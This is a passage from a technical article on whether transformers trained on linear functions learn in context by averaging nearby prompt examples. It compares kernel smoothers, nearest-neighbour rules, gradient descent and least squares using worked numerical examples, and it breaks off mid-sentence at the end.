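# Does in-context learning average the nearest examples? Tests on transformers trained on linear functions

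## Predicting a number from examples in a prompt

In-context learning means that a model improves its predictions by using examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). For example, a prompt might contain the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4), (4, 8) and (5, 10), followed by the number 3. Each pair is a prompt example, made up of an input $x_i$ and its output $y_i$. The number 3 is the query $x_q$, a new input whose output the model must predict. A hidden linear function, $y = 2x$, produced the pairs, so the correct prediction is 6.

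The correct answer, 6, is equally consistent with three explanations. The model could have fitted a line to the four points and taken the line's height at 3. It could have averaged the outputs of the two prompt examples with inputs closest to 3, (2, 4) and (4, 8), which also gives 6. Or its training may have contained this function so often that a few pairs are enough to retrieve it.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, a prompt containing worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, and had it complete the next case without further training. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training data.

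Language models can also predict numbers from examples in a prompt. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 examples from randomly drawn functions and measured the error of the next prediction. The errors were well below those expected from copying the output of the closest example. This is evidence against plain copying but only weak evidence against averaging, because the outputs carried random noise with the same variance as the functions themselves, and averaging several nearby examples would also cancel much of that noise.

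It is hard to learn much more from a language model, because nobody knows exactly which functions its training text contained. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers on functions they chose themselves.

### What an attention head computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer represents a prompt as a row of positions, each holding a vector (a list of numbers). Units called attention heads move information from one position to another.

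In each head, learned matrices turn the vector at every position into three new ones: a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (Every position has a query vector. It should not be confused with the query $x_q$, which is the last input in the prompt.) To compute its output at position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query vector $q_i$ with the key vector $k_j$ of each position $j$ up to and including $i$. It divides each product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and the result is a score:

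$$s_j = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors $v_j$:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

The weights are all positive and sum to one. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their values are the plain numbers 8, 4 and 2, the head outputs about 6.5. Equal scores would give the ordinary mean, 4.67. Each extra point of score multiplies a position's weight relative to the others by $e$, about 2.7, so a position that scores ten points higher than every other gets nearly all the weight.

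A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. It combines their outputs and adds the result to the vector already at each position. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The model stacks these layers, so the second layer's heads work on vectors the first has already changed. In the models discussed here, a mask limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions, so the model cannot use the correct answer when predicting it.

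Every softmax head therefore computes a weighted average of value vectors. These vectors need not be the outputs $y_i$ of the prompt examples, and from the second layer on they can mix information from many positions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, points out that an early layer can build a feature that a later layer uses for matching, and that attention can carry out iterative algorithms in this way. So a stack of averaging steps may compute something quite different from an average of the prompt's outputs.

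### Training on linear functions and nothing else

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, introduced the set-up on which most of the later experiments build. For each training prompt, a program draws a weight vector $w$ of $d = 20$ numbers from the standard normal distribution. From the same distribution it draws a series of inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, also of 20 numbers each, and for every input it computes the output

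$$y_i = w \cdot x_i = w_1 x_{i1} + w_2 x_{i2} + \dots + w_{20} x_{i,20}.$$

The prompt is the sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. It never contains $w$. (The word "weights" has two uses in this field: the vector $w$ belongs to the hidden function and changes with every prompt, while the weights of the transformer are what training adjusts.)

The transformer receives these numbers as vectors rather than as text. Each input occupies one position, and its output occupies the next. At the position of $x_i$, the model predicts $y_i$, and the mask lets this prediction depend only on $x_i$ and the pairs before it. A full prompt of 41 pairs therefore yields 41 predictions, the first made with no earlier examples and the last with 40. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the squared error averaged over all these predictions.

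In this literature, training "from scratch" means that the model starts from random weights and is never trained on text. Garg and colleagues used a model with 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and 9.5 million weights. They trained it for 500,000 steps on 64 new prompts per step, which covered 32 million different functions. They began with short prompts and inputs in which all but five coordinates were zero, then increased the prompt length and the number of nonzero coordinates in stages. This made training much faster and made little difference to the final accuracy. Training took about seven hours on one graphics card.

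For the test, they freeze the model and draw a new $w$. Since $w$ is 20 continuous random numbers, the chance that training included the same function is practically zero, so the model has to get its information about $w$ from the prompt examples. *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) describes a way to check for memorisation when training uses a limited set of weight vectors: take the error on new vectors and subtract the error on training vectors. If the difference is zero, the model gains nothing from having been trained on a function.

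The usual measure of accuracy is the normalised squared error, the squared error divided by the number of input dimensions:

$$\frac{(\hat{y} - w \cdot x_q)^2}{d}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction. Dividing by $d$ gives a predictor that always outputs zero an average score of 1, because $w \cdot x_q$ is a sum of $d$ independent products, each with mean zero and mean square one, and so has mean square $d$. In twenty dimensions, a score of 0.05 corresponds to a mean squared error of 1, or a typical miss of about 1 on outputs whose standard deviation is about 4.5. The zero predictor scores 1 only at the training scale. If a test doubles all the inputs, the outputs double too, and the zero predictor scores 4.

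Linear functions are a useful test because statisticians know the best possible predictor for them. Without noise, twenty prompt examples almost surely determine all twenty components of $w$, and least squares, the linear function with the smallest squared error on the prompt examples, recovers them. With fewer examples, many weight vectors fit the prompt perfectly, and the smallest of them gives the best prediction. This is because $w$ is equally likely to point either way along any direction the examples leave undetermined, so zero is the best guess there. If the outputs contain normally distributed noise, the best predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the right penalty strength as the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the components of $w$. An experimenter can therefore compare a trained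 transformer's prediction with the best possible one for every prompt, which is impossible for translation or summarising.

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, used a version with a single input variable, $f(x) = ax + b$. They distinguish two senses in which a model can "learn" such a function from a prompt. In the weaker sense, its error is close to zero when the test functions and inputs come from the same distribution as in training. In the stronger sense, it determines $a$ and $b$ from the prompt examples, and would then be right for inputs and coefficients of any size. Definitions in this literature mostly follow the weaker sense. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, define a model as in-context learning a class of functions up to a certain error if its expected error falls to that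 level once prompts are long enough. They note that ordinary least squares counts as an in-context learner under this definition. The definition does not specify how a model computes its predictions.

A transformer trained only on such prompts differs from a language model in its training as well as its size. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to using the same term for what both do. The small model has only ever processed lists of input-output pairs from one family of functions, and its test prompts come from that same family. A language model is trained to predict the next word in ordinary text, and its ability to use examples in a prompt emerges as a by-product. Garg and colleagues left open how far their findings apply to large language models.

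### Three claims about averaging

A transformer trained on linear functions might predict the output for a query by averaging the outputs of the prompt examples whose inputs are most similar to it. This is a natural idea because a softmax head computes a weighted average. Garg and colleagues compared their model with several rules, including nearest-neighbour averaging, which predicts the mean output of the $k$ prompt examples closest to the query. They included this rule because it might be easier to encode with attention than least squares. Their model came far closer to least squares than to nearest-neighbour averaging.

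"In-context learning is averaging" can mean at least three things, however, and they need different evidence.

The output claim is that the model's predictions match those of an averaging rule. Testing it means running the model and the rule on the same prompts and comparing their predictions, without looking inside the network. The choice of prompts matters because averaging and line fitting sometimes give identical predictions, as they do on the four pairs at the start of this section. Prompts of that kind, however many are used, can't show which of the two rules the model matches.

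The mechanism claim is that the model predicts by averaging the outputs of similar prompt examples. If this describes the whole computation, the predictions must match too, so a clear mismatch refutes both claims. A match does not establish the mechanism, because different computations can produce the same numbers. Finding a head that averages is not enough either, since all softmax heads do, and a picture of the attention weights is at most suggestive. *From Approximation to Emergence* sets a stricter standard for such explanations. They should identify particular components or internal variables, predict what happens on new examples, and hold up when an experimenter intervenes on those components.

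Proofs about what a transformer could compute are not direct evidence for or against either claim. For instance, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) constructs a transformer with a simplified form of attention that computes the exact least-squares solution of a simple regression task. This shows that suitable weights exist, but training may produce different ones. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) separates three kinds of evidence: constructions, comparisons between the outputs of trained models and those of standard algorithms, and, as preliminary evidence, traces of the algorithms' intermediate quantities inside the trained models.

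The universal claim is that all in-context learning is averaging, both in language models and in small transformers trained on regression. One task on which a model demonstrably does something else would refute this claim, but not weaker versions of it. For example, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) conjecture in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that heads which complete patterns in a "nearest neighbor" fashion account for most in-context learning in large models. They also use "in-context learning" more broadly, for any fall in a language model's prediction error from early to late in a text, whether or not the text contains examples of a task.

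Shen and colleagues found the same problem of scope in a rival explanation, that in-context learning is gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction used to train neural networks. They distinguish the claim that for a given task some weights make a transformer behave like gradient descent from the claim that any language model does so on any well-defined task, and they find that the evidence mostly supports the narrower claim. One of their arguments also applies to averaging. They showed LLaMA-7B, a language model, the same eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders, and its output probabilities changed with the order. Gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, and so does a mean over nearest neighbours. To explain LLaMA-7B's behaviour, an averaging account would have to make an example's similarity to the query depend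 partly on its place in the prompt.

Even a complete theory of learning from input-output pairs would cover only part of the universal claim. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) treats such learning as a narrow case within a range of abilities, from basic language processing to the flexible use of new information in the context.

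## How attention could average the nearest examples

The averaging account comes from research on language models. Olsson and colleagues studied a kind of attention head they call an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and copies the token that followed it. If a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

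The test for induction heads uses a sequence of random tokens followed by a repeat of the same sequence. An induction head must attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must make those tokens more probable (copying). Because the tokens are random, a head can't pass by relying on which words usually go together.

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. To give weight to the first "sat", the induction head has to compare the current token, "cat", with the token before "sat". But a head computes each score from the vectors at just two positions, and the vector for "sat" initially contains nothing about the token before it. The earlier head therefore copies each token's predecessor into that token's vector, and the induction head compares the current token with these copies.

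The researchers' conjecture about in-context learning in large models covers more than literal copying, which completes the sequence A B … A with B. In the "fuzzy" or "nearest neighbor" version, the earlier pair is A\* B\*, where A\* only resembles A, and the model completes A with something that resembles B\*. For instance, A\* and A might be the same word in English and French, so a head could translate a sentence by finding each word's counterpart and continuing from there.

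### The evidence from language models

Olsson and colleagues trained 34 language models, from one layer to 40 layers with 13 billion weights, and drew six arguments from them. The table gives their grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. "Attention-only" models have no feed-forward networks. A dash means they gave no grade.

| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with feed-forward networks | Large |
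|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads form just when in-context learning improves | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 2. Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| 3. Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | – |
| 4. Some induction heads also complete abstract patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
| 5. The known mechanism could extend to abstract patterns | Weak | – | – |
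| 6. Small and large models develop alike | – | – | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, is rated strong overall for both kinds of small model and medium for large ones.

For the first argument, the researchers measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), and induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, barely improved. For the second argument, the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer was enough to build an induction head, and one-layer models then improved too. For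 the third, they removed heads one at a time from the small models. In the attention-only ones, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads.

These three arguments provide little evidence about averaging similar examples, because they identify the heads by literal copying and don't separate its effect from that of fuzzy matching. In a replication published alongside the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced an induction head's attention in a two-layer attention-only model with a simple exact-matching rule. The rule recovered about 65% of the performance lost when the head was removed, and also matching on the two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. Fuzzy matching could explain the remaining quarter, but there are other possible explanations.

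The evidence for fuzzy matching is in the fourth and fifth arguments. The fourth describes individual heads in the 40-layer model that pass the tests for induction heads and also do something more abstract. One of them follows a sentence from English into French and German, with its attention on the word that comes next in meaning. Another handles a small classification task, in which each line of the prompt has two words and a label:

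- a month and an animal: 0
- a month and a fruit: 1
- a colour and an animal: 2
- a colour and a fruit: 3

When the model has to predict a label, this head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. For "January bird", it attends mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shares a word with the query. Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal.

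The classification head nearly fits the averaging account, since it finds prompt examples similar to the query and uses their labels. Its similarity measure is abstract and learned in training. Classification also tolerates some weight on wrong labels, because the model still chooses the correct label when that label has 65% of the weight. If the labels were quantities and the model output their weighted average, the other 35% would pull the answer away from the correct value.

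The fifth argument is that the mechanism should be generally useful, because a model with induction heads uses the earlier text as data points for a nearest-neighbour algorithm, and such algorithms improve with more data. The researchers worked out the mechanism in detail only in small attention-only models. They hypothesise that the abstract heads in large models do the matching in the same way, but on more sophisticated features than single tokens.

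Others soon connected this idea with numerical prediction. In a forum discussion of experiments in which GPT-3 fitted numerical data, one commenter wrote that if the paper was right, "a fairly simple mechanism not unlike kNN" ($k$ nearest neighbours) seemed to drive all in-context learning. This universal claim goes further than the paper's own conjecture.

### The circuit on pairs of numbers

The same two heads could work on a regression prompt $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n, x_q$:

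1. A head in an early layer gives all its weight to the preceding position. At the position of $y_i$, this copies in $x_i$, so the vector there now holds the whole pair.
2. A head in a later layer works at the position of the query $x_q$. It compares a query vector made from $x_q$ with key vectors made from the stored inputs, and gets a score $s(x_q, x_i)$ for each prompt example.
3. The softmax turns these scores into weights. The head uses the outputs $y_i$ as its values, so it returns their weighted sum.

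The later head also has to ignore the positions that hold only inputs, for example by giving them very low scores. The prediction is then

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, y_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s(x_q,\,x_i)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{n} e^{s(x_q,\,x_r)}}$$

Statisticians call such a rule a kernel smoother. It takes a weighted average of all the prompt outputs, with positive weights that sum to one and are larger for examples whose inputs are more similar to the query.

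How the smoother behaves depends on how strongly the scores differ. Suppose the score is the negative squared distance between the inputs, multiplied by a scale $\beta$:

$$s(x_q, x_i) = -\beta\,\lVert x_q - x_i \rVert^2$$

With the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4), (4, 8) and (5, 10) again and a query of 2.5, the correct answer is 5. If $\beta$ is 0, all the scores are equal, so every example gets a weight of one quarter and the prediction is the mean of the outputs, 6. With $\beta = 0.1$ the prediction is about 5.5, and with $\beta = 1$ it is about 4.2. At $\beta = 10$ the softmax puts practically all the weight on the nearest input, 2, and the head copies its output, 4.

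The smoother predicts exactly 5 when the scale is about 0.27, but that scale is right only for this query. If the query is 1, the same smoother predicts about 3.2, although the prompt contains the pair (1, 2).

### Distance and dot product

An attention head does not compute distances. Its scores are dot products, and the two can rank the same examples differently. Multiplying out the squared distance shows how they are related:

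$$-\beta\,\lVert x_q - x_i \rVert^2 = 2\beta\, x_q \cdot x_i \;-\; \beta\,\lVert x_i \rVert^2 \;-\; \beta\,\lVert x_q \rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every prompt example, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving a dot product minus a penalty for long inputs. The penalty also cancels if all the inputs have the same length, so a head that uses only the dot product can then reproduce a distance-based smoother exactly. When the lengths vary, such a head gives long inputs too much weight.

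With a single input variable, dot-product attention can give the most weight to an example far from the query. For the query 2.5, the dot products with the inputs 1, 2, 4 and 5 are 2.5, 5, 10 and 12.5. The input 5 gets the highest score, although it is the farthest from the query. A softmax over these scores gives a prediction of about 9.8, when the correct answer is 5.

The problem is smaller in twenty dimensions but still present. When all coordinates come from the standard normal distribution, as in the training prompts of Garg and colleagues, the dot product $x_q \cdot x_i$ typically varies by about 4.5 from one example to the next. The corresponding penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_i \rVert^2$, varies by about 3.2. The example with the largest dot product is therefore often not the nearest one.

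A transformer could correct for this by computing $\lVert x_i \rVert^2$ from the stored input in the first layer's feed-forward network and writing it into the same position, where the later head could include it in the key. So a poor match with one similarity measure does not rule out averaging under another, and experimenters testing the averaging account have to say which measure they assume.

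### Training can produce this circuit

Two studies show that training does produce the circuit, on tasks where copying or averaging is a good strategy.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used a task that looks much like regression. The prompt lists items and their labels, all random vectors, then repeats one of the items. The model has to output that item's label, and training minimises the squared error. They used a simplified transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. They proved that if all its weights start at zero and training follows the average gradient over all possible prompts, 19 numbers are enough to describe the weights throughout training, however large the model is.

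During training, three of the 19 grew large. One makes each label's position attend to the item before it, another matches the query to the stored items, and the third outputs the label found this way. When only these three could change, the model learned equally well and slightly faster.

The matching uses a plain dot product, which works because the query is always an exact copy of a prompt item. If the items have 100 coordinates drawn from the standard normal distribution, an item's dot product with itself is about 100, while its dot product with any other item is typically within about 10 of zero. The labels are independent, so the label of a merely similar item would be useless. The study shows that training can produce the circuit for real-valued vectors, but the task does not reward averaging over neighbours.

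*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) studies a task on which similar examples do help. For each prompt, a program draws a random rule that gives the probability of the next symbol after every possible combination of the last $k$ symbols. It then generates a sequence from that rule, and the model has to predict how the sequence continues. Earlier analyses described the induction head as finding the places where exactly the same $k$ symbols occurred before and counting what followed. But exact matches become rare as $k$ grows, so the counts are often too small to be reliable.

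D'Angelo and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that also uses partial matches. In the first layer, $k$ heads copy the last $k$ symbols into each position. In the second, a single head compares the current context with each earlier one. If $M_j$ is the number of places in which the $k$ symbols before position $j$ agree with the last $k$ symbols of the prompt, the head's weight on position $j$ is proportional to

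$$e^{\beta M_j}$$

The predicted probability of a symbol is the total weight of the positions where it occurs, divided by the weight of all positions. This is a kernel smoother whose similarity measure is the number of matching symbols. With $k = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a full match gets a weight of about 7.4, a match in one symbol gets 2.7, and no match gets 1. A very large $\beta$ restores exact counting. With $\beta = 0$, the head outputs each symbol's frequency.

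They then trained transformers on sequences with five symbols and $k = 2$, including a standard model with feed-forward networks. The trained models developed the same two stages, with heads that copy the previous one or two symbols followed by a head that spreads its weight over full and partial matches. The clearest case was a version of the task in which contexts with the same most recent symbol tend to have similar continuations. On this version, a construction with only two adjustable numbers predicted as well as the fully trained models. In the trained models whose matching weights the researchers examined, a match on the recent symbol also counted for more than a match on the older one, consistent with how the program generated the data.

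The models used partial matches even when the rules for different contexts were independent and a partial match therefore gave no information about the current context. In that case, mixing in other contexts kept the predictions from becoming too extreme when there were few exact matches. When the sequence began with a special start token, the models stopped using partial matches on this version of the task and instead put a fixed share of the attention on the start token. This has the same effect as adding a small constant to every count.

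A regression model could do something similar if the head put some of its attention on a position with a value of zero. This would pull every prediction towards zero. The weights on the outputs $y_i$ would then sum to less than one, so the rule would no longer be a kernel smoother in the sense used here.

These results are good evidence for averaging on this task, because both the predictions and the attention patterns are consistent with it. But the task is to predict a probability, and averaging past outcomes in similar situations is a natural way to estimate one. For a linear function, the outputs of nearby examples usually differ from the correct answer, and a model can do better by fitting the function.

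### Strict and loose versions of the claim

Nearest-neighbour averaging, or $k$-NN, is the simplest version to test. With $N_k(x_q)$ for the set of the $k$ prompt examples closest to the query, its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in N_k(x_q)} y_i$$

The rule needs a convention for prompts with fewer than $k$ examples. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs by Learning to Learn Discrete Functions* (2023), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues average all the outputs in such prompts and predict zero when there are no examples.

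A single softmax head can approximate this rule when $k$ is 1, with a very sharp softmax, or when $k$ equals the number of examples, with a flat one. For values of $k$ in between, it generally cannot. For the query 2.5 in the example above, 3-NN gives equal weight to the three nearest inputs, 2, 1 and 4, and none to the fourth, so it predicts $(4 + 2 + 8)/3 \approx 4.7$. A softmax over distances always weights the input 2 more heavily than 1 or 4, because 2 is closer, and it never gives the fourth example a weight of exactly zero.

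Naim and colleagues, who tested 3-NN on linear functions of one variable, credit Olsson and colleagues with the conjecture that an attention-only model averages the three nearest neighbours. But *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* does not state this in any of its six arguments. It describes its heads as doing a "fuzzy nearest neighbor match" in the fourth and compares the use of earlier text to "a nearest neighbor algorithm" in the fifth. It does not specify a number of neighbours, a measure of distance between numbers or a rule for averaging outputs in either argument. The 3-NN rule is one specific reading of these descriptions, so evidence against it does not rule out others.

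The main readings, from strict to loose, are these:

| Version | Measure of similarity | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| $k$-NN with a fixed $k$ | Distance between the inputs as given | The mean output of the $k$ nearest examples |
| Smoother with a fixed scale | Distance between the inputs as given | A weighted average of all outputs, with weights that fall with distance |
| Smoother with learned similarity | Any score that the model learns to compute from $x_q$ and $x_i$ | A weighted average of all outputs |
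| Smoother that adapts to the prompt | A score that can also depend on the other examples | A weighted average of all outputs |
| Fuzzy pattern completion | Similarity between internal representations | Something that resembles the outputs of similar examples |

Experimenters can test the first two directly by comparing each rule's predictions with the model's. The last, fuzzy pattern completion, is so loosely defined that it hardly conflicts with line fitting. A model could find the nearest example, take its output and adjust it for the difference between that example's input and the new one. This would count as fuzzy pattern completion, and with the right adjustment it would give the exact answer for any linear function.

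The claim that the model is a smoother that adapts to the prompt is almost as hard to refute. Positive weights that sum to one can average the outputs in the prompt to any number between the smallest and the largest. If the weights may depend on the outputs as well as the inputs, only a prediction outside this range counts against the claim.

The version with learned similarity is easier to test, even without knowing the similarity measure. Its weights are always positive and depend only on the inputs, so raising one output in the prompt and leaving everything else unchanged must raise the prediction.

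## What rival learning rules predict from the same prompt

A rule that fits a linear function can do the opposite: when one output in the prompt goes up, its prediction may go down. Two examples are enough to show this. The hidden weight vector is $w = (2, -1)$, and the prompt contains

- the input $x_1 = (1, 0)$ with the output $y_1 = 2$,
- the input $x_2 = (1, 1)$ with the output $y_2 = 1$,
- the query $x_q = (0, 1)$, for which the correct output is $-1$.

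The query is at distance 1 from $x_2$ and about 1.41 from $x_1$, so nearest-neighbour averaging with $k = 1$ predicts 1, the output of $x_2$. With $k = 2$, it predicts the mean of both outputs, 1.5. A kernel smoother based on squared distance, with a scale of 1, gives $x_2$ a weight of 0.73 and predicts about 1.27. All three predictions are positive, but the correct output is negative.

Each rival rule uses the examples to compute an estimate $\hat{w}$ of the hidden weight vector, then predicts $\hat{w} \cdot x_q$. The rules differ only in how they compute $\hat{w}$.

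### Four ways to estimate the weight vector

The simplest is the averaging estimator:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\, y_i$$

This rule averages the products of inputs and outputs. It gives no example more weight for being close to the query, so despite its name it is not nearest-neighbour averaging. If the coordinates of the inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the expected value of $x_i y_i$ is exactly $w$, which is why the rule uses the average product as its estimate. In any one prompt, though, the coordinates overlap by chance. In the example the products are $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, so $\hat{w} = (1.5, 0.5)$ and the prediction is 0.5. The second coordinate of $\hat{w}$ is positive because $x_2$, the only input with a nonzero second coordinate, has a positive output. That output is positive because of the first coordinate, but the estimator does not correct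 for this.

Gradient descent does correct for it, over several steps. It starts from a guess, measures the error on each example and moves the guess in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. With the mean squared error halved, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, define it, one step of size $\eta$ is

$$\hat{w} \;\leftarrow\; \hat{w} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{w}\cdot x_i)\, x_i$$

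If the first guess is zero, the errors $y_i - \hat{w}\cdot x_i$ equal the outputs $y_i$, and the first step gives the averaging estimator multiplied by the step size $\eta$. When $\eta = 1$, one step and the averaging estimator make the same prediction on every prompt.

After one step of size 1, the estimate $(1.5, 0.5)$ gives 1.5 for $x_1$, which is 0.5 too low, and 2 for $x_2$, which is 1 too high. The second step changes the estimate by half of $0.5\,(1,0) - 1\,(1,1)$, to $(1.25, 0)$, which lowers the prediction for the query to 0. The prediction reaches about $-0.44$ after five steps, $-0.81$ after ten and $-0.98$ after twenty.

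Least squares is where this process ends. When the examples determine $w$, its formula is

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $X$ is the matrix with the inputs as its rows and $y$ is the list of outputs. The last part, $X^\top y$, is the sum of the products $x_i y_i$, the same quantity that the averaging estimator uses. The inverse matrix corrects for the lengths of the inputs and the overlaps between their coordinates. In the example,

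$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top y = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{w} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the hidden vector, so the prediction is $-1$. Simple algebra gives the same answer. The first example gives $w_1 = 2$ and the second gives $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, so $w_2 = -1$.

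With fewer examples than dimensions, $X^\top X$ has no inverse, and least squares takes the smallest vector that fits. If the prompt contained only $x_1$, that vector would be $(2, 0)$, and the prediction for the query would be 0. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) explains that gradient descent from zero reaches the same vector because each step adds only multiples of the prompt's inputs, which keeps the estimate in their span.

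Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. It minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{w}\cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert \hat{w} \rVert^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, says the penalty was originally a remedy for matrices that are singular or nearly singular. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate in the example is $(1, 0)$ and the prediction is 0. This vector misses $y_1$ by 1 and has a penalty of 1, for a total of 2. The true vector fits both examples perfectly but has a penalty of $2^2 + (-1)^2 = 5$, for a total of 5.

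A penalty of 1 can mean different things in different papers. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which proves that transformers can approximate both ridge regression and least squares, divides the sum of squared errors by the number of examples, $n$. Its penalty must therefore be $n$ times smaller to give the same prediction as a penalty used with the undivided sum.

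### Label weights

All these rules, and the averaging rules too, have a common form:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, y_i$$

The coefficients $a_i$ are the label weights. They depend on the inputs and the query but not on the outputs. Shalizi (2024), in *Regression*, a textbook chapter, uses this form to compare the plain mean, $k$-NN, kernel smoothers and least squares. For $k$-NN, the label weight is $1/k$ for each of the $k$ nearest examples and zero for the rest. For the averaging estimator and ridge regression, the label weights are

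$$a_i = \frac{x_i \cdot x_q}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} x_q$$

Setting $\lambda$ to zero in the second formula gives the label weights of least squares, if the inverse exists. The rules compare as follows on the two-example prompt.

| Rule | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Sum | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of both outputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
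| Kernel smoother, scale 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 | 1.27 |
| Averaging estimator (one gradient step of size 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two gradient steps of size 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Least squares | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The averaging estimator gives $y_1$ zero weight because $x_1$ is perpendicular to the query, so their dot product is zero. Least squares gives $y_1$ a weight of $-1$ because the query equals $x_2 - x_1$, so any linear function that fits the examples outputs $y_2 - y_1 = 1 - 2 = -1$. If $y_1$ rose from 2 to 3, the least-squares prediction would fall from $-1$ to $-2$.

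Averaging requires label weights that are non-negative and sum to one, and in general the regression rules meet neither condition. The literature uses the terms more loosely. For example, von Oswald and colleagues write one gradient step from zero as a sum of outputs times similarities and call it "nonparametric kernel smoothing". The similarities are dot products, which can be negative and have no fixed sum, so this is not a kernel smoother in the sense used here. Von Oswald and colleagues also consider this view limited, because it fits only a single attention layer, while additional layers can carry out more steps. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) points out another difference from softmax averaging. Multiplying all the dot products by a constant leaves the relative weights of the examples unchanged, so rescaling them cannot concentrate the weight on the nearest ones.

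A sum of one is not enough to make a rule an average. Shalizi derives the label weights for a least-squares line with an intercept, $\hat{y} = ax + b$:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{(x_q - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})}{v}\right)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the inputs and $v$ is their variance. These weights always sum to one. For the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4), (4, 8) and (5, 10), the mean input is 3, so at a query of 3 every label weight is one quarter and the regression line gives the plain mean of the outputs, 6. At a query of 6, the weights are $-0.35$, $-0.05$, 0.55 and 0.85, and the prediction is 12, larger than any output in the prompt.

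A rule can give nearby examples more weight without averaging their labels. Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, propose replacing softmax attention with local linear regression, which fits a linear function to the examples, counts errors on nearby ones more heavily, and uses the fitted function to predict the value at the query. This prediction is a weighted sum of the labels. The weights sum to one, but some can be negative, unlike those in an ordinary average. With enough examples and no noise or regularization penalty, the rule is exact for any linear function. On such prompts, a model that used it would make the same predictions as least squares, even though it would rely mostly on nearby examples.

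### The limit on averages

Non-negative weights that sum to one restrict what a rule can predict. If $y_{\max}$ is the largest output in the prompt, then

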